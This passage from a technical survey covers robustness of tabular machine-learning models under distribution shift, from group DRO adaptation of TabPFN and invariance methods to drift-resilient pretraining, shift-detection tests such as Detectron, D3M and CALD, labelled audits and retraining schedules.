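Kim, Jo and Chae try to get the benefits of group DRO without recorded groups. Their method, DR-TFM, starts from a pretrained foundation model, mainly TabPFN-3, and uses the model's internal representations of the training rows to cluster them within each label. The clusters then serve as the groups.

DR-TFM changes very little of the model. TabPFN-3's probability for a label is the total attention it gives to training rows with that label. For a new row, the model computes a list of numbers $u$, called the query, and compares it with a similar list $k_i$ for each training row. DR-TFM trains a small network $s$ that rescales the query, so that the attention given to training row $i$ is

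$$\alpha_i \propto \exp\left(k_i^\top (u \odot s(u))\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This network has 8,320 parameters, 0.016% of the total.

Kim and colleagues illustrate the effect on simulated data in which two large groups supply 90% of the training rows and two small groups supply the rest. For a typical new row from a small group, the share of attention on training rows from the same group rose from 23% before adaptation to 56% afterwards. For the large groups, this share fell from 97% to 64%, so the model relied less on the majority in both cases.

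They then tested DR-TFM on five public datasets and on census data from Arizona, Massachusetts and Michigan, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They scored each model on four groups at a time, such as men and women with high and low incomes, and took the accuracy of the worst group. The next table shows this worst-group accuracy, averaged over attributes such as sex and race.

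Two variants use group DRO, with clusters from k-means or a Gaussian mixture model. Two others, called multi-source, form several subsets of the training rows by clustering or random sampling. The original model makes predictions from each subset, and training minimises the loss against the worst mixture of those predictions. The last two rows give the results when the method used the true groups.

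| Worst-group accuracy | Arizona | Massachusetts | Michigan | Trained in Massachusetts, tested in Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3, unadapted | 59.9% | 77.0% | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Group DRO, k-means | 70.4% | 70.9% | 71.9% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO, mixture model | 71.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% | 67.0% |
| Multi-source, clustered | 69.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% | 70.5% |
| Multi-source, random | 70.3% | 73.9% | 71.1% | 66.9% |
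| Group DRO, true groups | 76.4% | 79.3% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Multi-source, true groups | 75.1% | 77.6% | 75.8% | 76.6% |

Averaged over the three states, every variant improved on the original model's 66.8%. In Massachusetts, however, all four variants without true groups reduced performance on the worst group, while both variants with true groups improved it. The same happened when Kim and colleagues trained on Massachusetts data and tested on Michigan data. For that transfer, they suggest that the estimated groups did not match the groups used for scoring.

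Results for other foundation models support this explanation. Kim and colleagues applied the k-means variant to TabPFN-3.5, EXAONE, TabFM and Causilo. In Massachusetts, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 to 12.3 points for all four models with estimated groups, and rose for all four with true groups. Massachusetts also had less room for improvement, since TabPFN-3's worst group was six points below the average of the groups there, compared with 18 in Arizona. The problem could not be detected on the validation data, because progress was measured on the estimated groups there too.

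On the five public datasets, the k-means variant raised average worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 72.6% with two clusters per label, but only to 61.4% with eight. The groups are defined partly by the label, so a model can improve its score by predicting the rarer label more often. In the online-shopping data, for example, only about 15% of visits end in a purchase. Weighting the labels equally during fine-tuning reached only 48.4%, but none of the 30 baselines moved the 50% probability cut-off.

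The higher score may also come with lower overall accuracy. A lender whose customers default 15% of the time gets 85% accuracy by predicting repayment for everyone. A model that catches 80% of defaulters but wrongly flags 25% of the others raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 75%, but lowers overall accuracy to about 76%. Kim and colleagues report the average and the minimum over equally weighted groups, neither of which would show this drop.

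They also tried the chi-squared set on the same small network. On the five datasets, worst-group accuracy was 47.3% with the plain average loss. It was lower at every robust setting tested, falling to 37.1% at the most extreme. On the census data, too, every robust setting had lower worst-group accuracy than the plain average loss. Row-level DRO is therefore hard to justify when the aim is to protect particular groups.

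Group DRO is fast enough to be practical. DR-TFM took 24 seconds per result on average, including tuning, compared with 5 for TabPFN-3 alone and 214 for ordinary fine-tuning. Group DRO is worth trying when the analyst can name the groups whose shares may change and has labelled validation rows from each. Fair-TabICL is simpler and worth trying first. It only balances the groups among the rows given to a foundation model, and without any training it reached 72.0% on the five datasets, compared with 73.7% for DR-TFM with true groups. If the groups are unknown, the Massachusetts result is a reason to keep the ordinary model unless a test on plausible groups favours the adapted one.

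### Relationships that hold in every domain

Group DRO cannot prepare a model for a region whose customers resemble none of the old groups. Invariance methods aim at this harder problem. They look for relationships that hold in all the training domains, on the theory that such relationships will hold in new domains too.

The theory's premise is that if a model uses all the direct causes of the label, and the mechanism that turns them into the label stays the same, then $P(Y \mid \text{causes})$ stays the same even when the distribution of the causes changes greatly. If the model uses consequences of the label instead, the probability of the label given those features may change even though the mechanism has not.

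Suppose a bank predicts monthly spending $Y$ from salary $X_1$ and card bill $X_2$. In suitable units, spending equals salary plus random variation with variance 1, and the card bill equals spending plus further variation with variance $v$, since people pay for some things in cash. In one region, $v = 0.25$, and the best prediction there is $0.2X_1 + 0.8X_2$. In general, the mean squared error of this model is

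$$0.04 + 0.64\,v ,$$

which is 0.2 in that region. A model that uses salary alone has an error of 1 everywhere.

If the bank expands to a region where cash is more common, the model that uses the card bill gets worse, but it still has a lower error than the salary model until $v$ exceeds 1.5, six times its original value. The salary model, which ignores the card bill, has the lower worst-case error if $v$ can be arbitrarily large.

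Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), proposed by Arjovsky and colleagues in 2019, tries to find stable relationships without being told which columns are causes. Its practical version minimises

$$\sum_{e}\left[R_e(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{d}{dw}R_e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right],$$

where $R_e(f)$ is the average loss of model $f$ in training domain $e$. The penalty is zero if a slight rescaling of the model's output would not improve it in any domain. With a second training region where $v = 1$, the penalty is zero for the salary model. The model with the card bill has no penalty in the region it was fitted to, but about 0.92 in the other. Its total loss is 0.88, compared with 2 for the salary model, so IRM prefers the salary model once $\lambda$ is above about 1.2. A related method, risk extrapolation (REx), penalises differences between the domains' losses.

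The penalty can detect only instability that appears in the training data. If both training regions had the same $v$, IRM could not identify the card bill as an unstable predictor. An analyst with only one domain cannot use these methods.

### Testing causal features on 16 tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the theory on 16 yes-or-no tasks, 14 from TableShift. They sorted each table's columns by their likely relation to the label, using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a column causal only if it almost certainly affects the label and it is hard to argue that the label affects the column. A larger "arguably causal" set added columns that plausibly affect the label, or whose effect may run both ways.

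In the diabetes task, four of the 25 columns counted as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. The arguably causal set had 17 columns and included obesity and diet, since diabetes can result from how people eat and can also change it. Six columns, including high blood pressure and heart disease, counted as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes probably affects them.

Nastl and Hardt tuned each type of model separately on each set of columns and chose settings by accuracy on $P$. They trained 42,000 models for the main results. In all 16 tasks, models that used every column had the highest accuracy both in and out of distribution, up to statistical error, and models that used the arguably causal set did better than those that used the strictly causal one.

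The causal models were no more stable either. In seven tasks, their shift gap was significantly larger than that of models that used all columns. Their gap was smaller only for hospital mortality, where they predicted the majority label for everyone. In seven tasks, the causal models did little more than predict the majority label.

The most surprising result was that adding anti-causal columns to the causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks that had them. Models using only the anti-causal columns did no better in distribution than a constant answer, and in two of the tasks they did extremely badly after the shift.

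Nastl and Hardt also tested methods designed to find stable patterns automatically. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, neither IRM nor REx improved on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal columns. Algorithms that infer causes from data often found no causes. One of them, the PC algorithm, identified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

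Part of the disadvantage comes from discarding information. For predicting the length of an intensive-care stay, the strict set kept only five of 7,491 columns. The lost information doesn't explain why methods that used every column also failed to help. Some columns may have been sorted wrongly, but removing single causal columns or adding single columns to the larger set did not change the main conclusion. Almost none of the 500 random sets of columns per task beat the full set.

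The exception was the task of predicting whether students answer questions correctly. Models for this task did better in new schools when they were trained without the column for the skill being tested, such as rounding. That skill almost certainly affects whether a student answers correctly, so the exception is not evidence for causal models.

### The reply from causal research

Nastl and Hardt claim to show only that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in tables like these, not that the theory is wrong. Rothenhäusler and colleagues, who work on causal methods, had already shown that under mild changes, a model that uses only causes can have a much higher error than the best available model. In Nastl and Hardt's own simulations, too, causal features perform better only when the shift is strong, as in the card-bill example.

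The theory also requires all the direct causes to be in the table. As the job-security example showed, a missing cause can produce concept shift even when the full mechanism is stable. Census and hospital tables usually omit important causes. Proponents can therefore argue that the 16 tasks are a poor test of the theory, but these omissions also limit its practical value.

Medicine offers a better case for causal reasoning. Nastl and Hardt cite predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital as a task where recent research suggests causal methods could help. In a well-known set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them more aggressively. A model trained on these records would predict lower risk for patients with asthma. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, these patients would lose the treatment that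 had kept their death rate low.

That case involves a specific, foreseeable change to the process behind one column. Nastl and Hardt argue that proponents need to provide real benchmark datasets on which their methods succeed. Until then, using all columns is the better default. Removing a column is worth considering when there is a concrete reason to expect its meaning to change, as with antibiotic orders in the Epic sepsis model. Training one model with the column and one without it, then testing both on a held-out domain, takes much less work than a general invariance method.

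### Giving the model a clock

Time periods are domains with an order, so a model may be able to learn how the data changed in the past and extend that pattern into the future. Giving the model a plain date column is an unreliable way to do this, as the example of flat prices showed.

Besides their validation split, Cai and Ye proposed a temporal embedding for neural networks. It represents a time $t$ by Fourier terms, which are pairs of waves:

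$$\sin\frac{2\pi k t}{T}, \qquad \cos\frac{2\pi k t}{T}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K .$$

Here $T$ is the length of a cycle, such as a week or a year. The first pair of yearly waves places 31 December next to 1 January, whereas numbering the days of the year puts them 364 apart. Terms with larger $k$ repeat several times a year and let the network fit sharper patterns, such as a rise in spending before Christmas. The network receives the values of these waves along with the ordinary columns.

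The embedding can help only with cycles that the network can learn from the data. If defaults rise steadily through a single year of records, the rise might be seasonal and end in January, or it might be a trend that continues. With several years of records, the network can learn which it is. The embedding cannot predict events that don't follow a regular cycle, such as a recession or a new law.

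*Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, from December 2025, uses time in another way. It starts from the observation that the same number can mean different things in different years, and lets the network adjust the scale and skewness of each column over time. A simplified version, without the skewness, is

$$\tilde{x}_j = \gamma_j(t)\,x_j + \beta_j(t),$$

where the network learns the functions $\gamma_j$ and $\beta_j$ for column $j$.

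Suppose that average income was 40,000 ten years ago, with a standard deviation of 10,000, and that both have since risen by 30%, to 52,000 and 13,000. Someone who earned 30,000 then was one standard deviation below average, and so is someone who earns 39,000 now. Setting $\gamma$ to $1/10{,}000$ then and $1/13{,}000$ now, with $\beta = -4$ both times, gives both people the value −1, so a model trained on old loans can treat them alike.

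Whether the model should treat the two incomes alike depends on the task. If default risk depends on a person's income relative to others', the adjustment removes a misleading difference. If it depends on whether income covers a fixed repayment amount, 39,000 is safer than 30,000, and the adjustment hides this. A network that learns the functions from data can fit either case, but it still has to extrapolate them beyond the last training date.

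Cai and Ye report that combining the temporal embedding with their improved split made neural networks more effective on TabReD, and the later paper also reports improvements there. Much of the gain may come from the split alone, so a company should adopt it before adding anything to the model. The evidence for recommending either method generally is thin, because both come from the same researchers and were tested mainly on the same eight datasets. They are most promising for neural networks trained on several complete cycles of data. For boosted trees, columns for the month and weekday are a simpler way to capture seasons.

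### Pretraining on tables that drift

A foundation model can learn how to respond to drift before it sees the user's data. Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024), in *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, did this by changing the artificial tables used in pretraining. In the original TabPFN's generator, each value $v$ in a causal graph comes from the values that influence it, with fixed weights. Drift-Resilient TabPFN lets some of the weights depend on the period $c$:

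$$v = h\left(\sum_{u} w_{uv}(c)\,u,\; \varepsilon\right).$$

The sum is over the values $u$ that influence $v$, the function $h$ is random, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. A second, smaller causal model takes the period as input and determines how the weights change. One hidden variable in this second model can influence several weights, so changes in different parts of the table can be related. For example, a new policy might affect both loan applications and repayments.

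Changing a weight that leads into a feature changes that feature's distribution, while changing one that leads from a feature to the label produces concept shift. In pretraining, the network receives labelled rows from earlier periods and predicts the labels of rows from later ones, with every row marked by its period. It therefore trains on many histories in which the earlier data no longer represent the later data.

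In the earlier example of 100 loans, a network pretrained on artificial tables with one sudden change can learn to predict a default rate of about 21% instead of 16%. If default rates in the artificial tables often keep moving in the same direction, the best prediction for a third period may be higher still. Two periods cannot establish a trend, so the prediction is only as accurate as the generator's assumptions about drift.

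Helli and colleagues tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN on 18 small datasets, ten real and eight artificial. They compared it with boosted trees, the original TabPFN and methods from Wild-Time, an earlier benchmark of shifts over time. None of 13 methods had consistently beaten ordinary training on that benchmark. Drift-Resilient TabPFN raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 68.8% to 74.4% and AUC from 0.786 to 0.832 compared with the strongest competitors. Its training and prediction took 10.9 seconds on average, without tuning.

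These are large improvements, but the researchers designed the artificial datasets as simple illustrations of drift, which suits a model pretrained on gradual changes. The baselines also date from 2024 or earlier, so they predate the much stronger foundation models of 2026.

A later test was less favourable. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) mainly proposes a monitor for foundation models, but it also tests Drift-Resilient TabPFN on its 14 datasets. Using it lowered accuracy on the shifted rows by 1.4 points on average, and by 2.2 points on the seven datasets where shift had significantly lowered accuracy. Shift still significantly lowered accuracy on all seven.

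Few of these datasets resemble the problem the model was built for. Half consist of images or text that another network had converted into columns of numbers, and the three datasets that became measurably worse were all derived from images. Only one of the 14, a table of calls made by a Portuguese bank, is split by date. The split separates the summer of 2008 from the months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. This dataset was not among the seven with a significant loss, so the result for those seven provides no evidence about drift over time.

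Most of the other splits also give the model no history to learn from. In the heart-disease data, the labelled rows come from Cleveland and the new ones from Hungary. In the forest data, the labelled and new rows come from different elevations, and TabPFN's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 6.9%. A network that has learned to extend changes from one period to the next cannot infer what grows above 3,000 metres from plots below 2,500. The test does show that pretraining on drift over time is not a general defence against other kinds of shift. Nguyen and colleagues see this result as a reason to check for harmful shift before relying on an adapted model.

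Drift-Resilient TabPFN is worth trying on a small table with reliable dates and several past periods, because a trial takes seconds. The analyst can hold out the latest periods and compare it with a current foundation model and tuned boosted trees, giving each model the same rows and dates. For a new hospital or region, or for a table with only one past period, the evidence favours the ordinary models.

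## Monitoring a model after deployment

The owner of a deployed model can monitor the features of new rows, the model's errors, or both. Features are available immediately, but a change in them may not affect accuracy.

Suppose that half of a lender's applicants apply online, half have a low income, and the two are unrelated. The model predicts repayment for everyone and is right 85% of the time, both online and at the branches. If the online share rises to 80%, accuracy stays at 85%. If the low-income share rises to 80% instead, accuracy falls to 79%. The population stability index is 0.42 in both cases, far above the usual threshold of 0.25 for a major change, so an alarm based on the features would not distinguish between the two shifts.

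Vovk and colleagues compared the two kinds of alarm by training models on white wines and testing them on red ones. They used conformal martingales, the betting tests described earlier, with an alarm threshold of 100. When the test measured only how far each wine's features were from the training data, the median alarm came at the 29th red wine. When it used prediction errors, the delay was 55 wines for an MLP, whose accuracy fell the most, and 70 for a random forest. A model that still predicts well on the new rows would not set off the error-based alarm and does not need retraining.

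### Labelled audits

The most direct check is to draw a random sample of new rows, obtain their labels and measure the model's accuracy. The sample size depends on the smallest loss worth detecting. To detect a fall from accuracy $a_0$ to $a_1$, the analyst needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{a_1(1-a_1)}}{a_0-a_1}\right)^2$$

labelled rows. For a one-sided test at the 5% level, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall, $z_\beta$ is 0.842. A fall from 85% to 80% then requires

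$$\left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.357 + 0.842 \times 0.4}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 340$$

rows, and the analyst raises an alarm if accuracy in the sample is below about 81.8%. A fall to 75% takes only about 90 rows, but a fall to 83% takes about 2,040 and a fall to 84% about 8,000.

This calculation treats the original 85% as known. If that figure comes from a held-out sample no larger than the audit, each sample needs about 710 rows. The formula also assumes independent rows, so a hospital should sample one visit per patient.

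With 12 monthly audits at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. The Bonferroni correction lowers this to at most 5% but raises the required sample size to about 650 rows a month.

Accuracy may also be the wrong metric to audit. For the veterans' risk score, accuracy stayed the same while the share of flagged patients who had the outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. An audit of about 540 flagged patients would have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. The model flags a tenth of all patients, so a random sample would need about 5,400 patients to include that many flagged ones.

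### Late and missing labels

A hospital that predicts 30-day readmission can audit January's discharges in early March, but Hand's bank would have to wait two years. A lender can shorten the wait by comparing new loans with earlier ones at the same age. If 2% of last year's borrowers missed a payment in their first three months and the true rate is now 3%, about 1,400 new loans are enough to detect the rise with 80% power. This works as a warning only if early missed payments still predict default as they did before.

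Lenders also see repayment only for the applicants they accept. Suppose a lender accepts high earners and rejects low earners, whose default rate then rises from 25% to 37%. The lender's repayment records will never show the change. It can detect such changes by accepting a small random share of the applicants it would normally reject. About 87 such loans would detect this rise with 80% power, and 22 to 32 of them would default. If the lender accepts one in ten of these applicants, each one it accepts should count ten times in an estimate for all applicants.

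Acting on predictions can distort labels in other ways. If a model flags a patient as likely to be readmitted and staff prevent the readmission, the correct warning will look like a false alarm. An audit would then underestimate the model's accuracy.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A model's own probabilities can provide an estimate of accuracy before any labels arrive. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are correct. Its expected accuracy on $m$ new rows is then its average confidence:

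$$\hat a = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_y\, p(y \mid x_i).$$

In the original lending example, the model assigns a 95% probability of repayment to high earners and 75% to low earners. The table compares estimated and true accuracy after each type of shift.

| | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 85% |
| Covariate shift | 79% | 79% |
| Concept shift | 85% | 79% |
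| Label shift | 84.5% | 79% |

The method needs probabilities that are still calibrated on the new rows. Under label shift, the analyst can restore calibration with the Bayes correction from the section on adapting a model, which brings the estimate to the correct 79%. Under concept shift, the analyst can't make such a correction without labels. *Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) used a related method to estimate F1. The paper reports that that method can underestimate changes in performance under concept shift and that its estimates were less accurate in preliminary tests on other real datasets.

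Calibrating a model on old data does not guarantee calibration on new data. *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020) illustrates this with a random forest under simulated covariate shift. The average difference between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.023 before calibration. It rose to 0.047 after calibration on the old data, but fell to 0.017 when calibration used importance weights. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) also found that calibrating on old data can be worse than not calibrating at all.

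Garg and colleagues (2022) proposed using a confidence threshold instead. Suppose a model is right on 850 of 1,000 held-out rows. The analyst finds the confidence level that exactly 850 of those rows exceed, say 0.62. If 790 of 1,000 new rows exceed 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 79%. The probabilities need not be calibrated, so the method still works if the model is always overconfident to the same degree. But the share of rows above the threshold must still match accuracy after the shift, an assumption that concept shift also breaks.

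Nguyen and colleagues tested a simple confidence check on TabPFN, using the datasets from *When to Trust a PFN*. The check raises an alarm when the model's average confidence on a new batch is too far below the average probability it gave to the correct labels of known rows. On the two ordinary tables with a harmful shift, the check raised an alarm for 98% of the heart-disease batches and all the forest batches. Results varied widely on five tables where accuracy had fallen little or had risen. The check raised no alarm for any batch of census income or diabetes data, for 75% of batches from a second census dataset, or for 62% of credit-card batches. It raised a false alarm for every batch of the Portuguese bank's marketing data, because the model became much less confident while its accuracy fell by only 4.4 points. These results don't show how accurately the check estimates the loss.

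### Detectron and D3M

Disagreement methods are meant to find predictions that the training data do not firmly support. If a second model can fit the training data as well as the deployed model does but gives different predictions for some new rows, the deployed model's predictions for those rows are uncertain.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a test based on this idea. Detectron uses the deployed model's training algorithm to train a new model that predicts the known labels correctly but disagrees with the deployed model on the new rows. When there are two possible labels, it gives each new row the opposite of the deployed model's prediction as its label. Each training row has a weight of 1, and each new row has a weight of $1/(m+1)$, where $m$ is the number of new rows. With 20 new rows, their total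 weight is $20/21$, so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than getting one more training row right.

Detectron removes the rows on which the new model disagrees and trains another model on the rest, up to five models in all. It calculates the share of new rows on which at least one of these models disagrees. To set the threshold, it repeats the procedure on 100 samples of held-out rows from the original distribution. An alarm at the 5% level means this share was higher for the new rows than for about 95% of those samples. A variant compares the uncertainty of the models' combined predictions instead.

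Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron with XGBoost on heart-disease data from different hospitals. The table gives the share of shifted samples that each method detected, by the number of rows in the sample.

| Method | 10 rows | 20 rows | 50 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, uncertainty | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Classifier that tells old from new | 15% | 51% | 98% |
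| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, predicted probabilities | 13% | 22% | 46% |

Detectron therefore helps most when few rows are available. However, each check takes a lot of computation because it involves training several models, and the original training data must remain available throughout deployment. The heart-disease experiment contains only a harmful shift, so it cannot show whether Detectron avoids raising an alarm on harmless ones.

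*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that avoids the retraining. D3M trains a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over scores instead of a single set of scores. For each batch of new rows, it draws many random sets of predictions from this distribution, measures how often each set differs from the network's ordinary predictions, and keeps the highest rate. It raises an alarm if that rate is unusually high compared with the rates for batches of known rows. D3M needs no training data after deployment, but it works only with models trained by gradient descent, so it can't be used with boosted trees.

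On the same heart-disease data, D3M detected the shift in 38% of samples with 10 rows, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50. The results varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for 50 rows. The published comparison favours D3M because it uses a 10% false-alarm rate for D3M, while the figures for the other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues obtained at 5%. It also omits the better version of Detectron.

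Hospital records provide a more useful test because they include a shift that did little harm. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues trained a model to predict death within 14 days, using patients from before 2018. Its performance hardly changed in later half-years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When they trained a model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients at deployment, performance fell, and both D3M and the methods they compared it with detected the change.

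### CALD

Detectron repeats a model's training on the user's table, but a tabular foundation model is not trained on that table. Nguyen and colleagues therefore designed CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), which briefly retrains only the decoder, the final layers that turn the network's internal representation of a row into label probabilities.

In their experiments, the foundation model reads 1,024 labelled rows as usual. CALD also needs 128 other labelled rows from the old distribution, called the anchor, and a batch of 128 unlabelled new rows. It first records the model's predicted label $\hat y(x)$ for each new row. It then takes 50 small training steps to lower

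$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{(x,y)\in A} -\ln q(y \mid x) \;+\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c\ne \hat y(x)} -\ln q(c \mid x),$$

where $A$ is the anchor, $B$ is the new batch, $C$ is the number of possible labels and $q$ is the model's predicted probability. The first term rewards correct predictions on the anchor. The second rewards the model for contradicting its own earlier predictions on the new rows. With two labels, a new row adds 2.30 to the second sum if the model still gives its original prediction 90% probability, and 0.69 if it gives it 50%.

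After the 50 steps, CALD records the anchor loss, which is the first term alone, and restores the original decoder. If the new rows resemble the anchor, changing the predictions on the new rows also worsens those on the anchor, so the anchor loss stays high. If the new rows differ from the anchor, the decoder can change its predictions on them and still fit the anchor, so the anchor loss falls. An unusually low anchor loss is therefore a sign of shift.

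To decide what counts as low, CALD runs the same procedure on 50 batches from the old distribution. It raises an alarm if the new batch's loss is below the 5th percentile of those 50 losses. If nothing has changed and the analyst fixed all the settings in advance, the chance of a false alarm is at most $0.05 + 1/51$, or about 7%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with two foundation models, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which gave seven harmful and seven benign shifts. They also ran 15 other detection methods. The next table averages the published results for CALD and three of the others.

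| Method | Alarm on harmful shift | Silence on benign shift |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Highest predicted probability | 95% | 45% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov, predicted probabilities | 88% | 47% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94% | 17% |

CALD with TabICL had the best balance of the methods tested. With TabPFN, it did no better overall than checking the model's highest predicted probability. Both versions raised false alarms on at least 92% of batches from the bank-marketing and diabetes datasets. The label "benign" is debatable for the bank data, though, because many companies would want to know about a loss of 4.4 points.

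The evidence that CALD detects moderate harmful shifts in tables is weak. Of the seven harmful shifts, five come from images and text and only two from ordinary tables. The shift in the forest data is so extreme that most methods detect it every time. In the heart-disease data, both versions of CALD detected 71% of the shifted batches, while maximum mean discrepancy detected all of them.

The results also depend partly on how Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate, the size of each training step. For each dataset and model, they tried three rates and kept the largest that gave a stable difference between the old rows and rows they knew to be shifted. A company monitoring a new model would not have such rows, and the 7% guarantee does not cover this selection. With one fixed rate for all datasets, the average AUC for detecting shift fell by only 0.005, and the average false alarm rate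 on unshifted data stayed between 6% and 7%. Some individual results changed much more, with AUC falling by 0.227 for TabICL on one image dataset.

CALD's theoretical support is also limited. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently extreme shift lowers the expected anchor loss, but the theorem's condition held on none of the ten benchmarks they checked. They then measured interference directly and found that, on nine of the ten, contradicting the new rows interfered less with fitting the anchor than contradicting old rows did. The proposed explanation may therefore be right, even though the theorem does not establish it for these datasets.

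Using the confidence check together with CALD reduced false alarms. In an experiment with TabPFN and a fixed learning rate, CALD alone detected 80% of harmful shifts and raised no alarm on 50% of benign ones. When both methods had to raise an alarm, the figures were 77% and 83%. The confidence check alone reached 97% and 76% and needs no retraining, so it is the better method to try first.

Neither method can detect pure concept shift. When Nguyen and colleagues changed the labels of new rows but kept their features, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. On nine of ten datasets, CALD's ability to distinguish the new rows from the old ones hardly changed. Audits are therefore still necessary, although monitoring without labels can provide an early warning.

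### After an alarm

The first thing to check is the data pipeline. If a supplier has started to record income in thousands, the fix is to convert the units back. Retraining on the faulty column would make the model depend on the error, so it would fail again once someone corrected the column. Comparing missing values, categories, units and column ranges with the training data takes little time and needs no labels.

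If the data are sound, an audit can show whether accuracy has fallen. With enough labels, the loss decomposition described earlier can then separate the effect of a change in the features from the effect of a change in how the outcome depends on them. Retraining is worthwhile only if a new model would do better. In the covariate-shift version of the lending example it would not, so the lender needs a more informative column.

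Before replacing a model, its owner can run the new one alongside it without acting on the new predictions, and compare the two as labels arrive. If errors are dangerous and no better model is ready, the owner may have to withdraw the current one. But Ginsberg and colleagues point out that if a test shows a model is unsafe for one hospital, patients there may receive worse care than patients at hospitals that can use it. The decision to withdraw a model should depend on whether the degraded model is still better than what staff would use without it.

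### When to retrain

Vovk and colleagues use conformal martingales to decide when to retrain a model. They divide the training data into three parts. For each part, they train a model on the other two and start a betting test, which runs first on the part left out and then on new labelled rows. The owner retrains when two of the three stakes reach 100. If the data distribution hasn't changed, each stake has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100, so the expected number that do is at most 0.03. A false alarm requires at least two to do so, so its probability is at most 1.5%.

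This rule becomes less sensitive over time, because a stake shrinks while the data stay the same. Vovk and colleagues therefore add a statistic called CUSUM, which measures how much the stake has grown since its lowest point:

$$\gamma_n = \max_{i<n} \frac{S_n}{S_i},$$

where $S_n$ is the stake after $n$ rows. If a stake falls from 1 to 0.001 and then rises to 0.5, it is still far below 100, but CUSUM is 500.

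Under their fixed schedule, the owner sets a retraining date in advance and retrains earlier only after an alarm. For a planned lifespan of a million rows, they set the CUSUM threshold at 400,000, again for two of the three tests. In simulations, each test had a less than 1% chance of a false alarm, so the total for both rules is at most 3%. They also suggest an alarm when CUSUM exceeds four times the number of rows so far, because a change between about the 1,000th and 100,000th row could otherwise go undetected for a long time.

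Their variable schedule doesn't set a retraining date in advance. It replaces the maximum in CUSUM with a sum and retrains the model when two of the three sums reach the target lifespan. In simulations of a single test with no change, a target of a million rows gave an average lifespan of 1.125 million. But a quarter of the runs ended before 320,000 rows and another quarter lasted beyond 1.56 million, which makes retraining hard to plan.

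*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) tested a similar method on simulated data whose average changed. The method's delays in detecting the change were not significantly worse than those of the best classical methods, which need to know the distributions before and after the change.

After an alarm, the model's owner must also decide which old rows to keep for retraining. Vovk and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research, running a test backwards from the newest rows until it detects a change, then retraining on the rows newer than that point.

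Their experiments measure false alarms and delays, but don't test whether scheduled or triggered retraining gives more accurate models. The better choice probably depends on the kind of drift. After a sudden change at a random time, a lender that retrains once a year uses an outdated model for six months on average, and a prompt alarm would shorten that. A schedule suits slow drift better, because detecting a one-point fall in accuracy takes about 8,000 labels. The benefit of frequent retraining probably also varies between datasets, since Cai and Ye found that more recent training rows helped far more on TabReD's property-price dataset than on its others.

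The fixed schedule with early alarms covers both kinds of drift and is a sensible default. A company can test it by replaying past years of its own records under each rule and comparing the accuracy of the resulting models. The replay must release each label only when it would have arrived.
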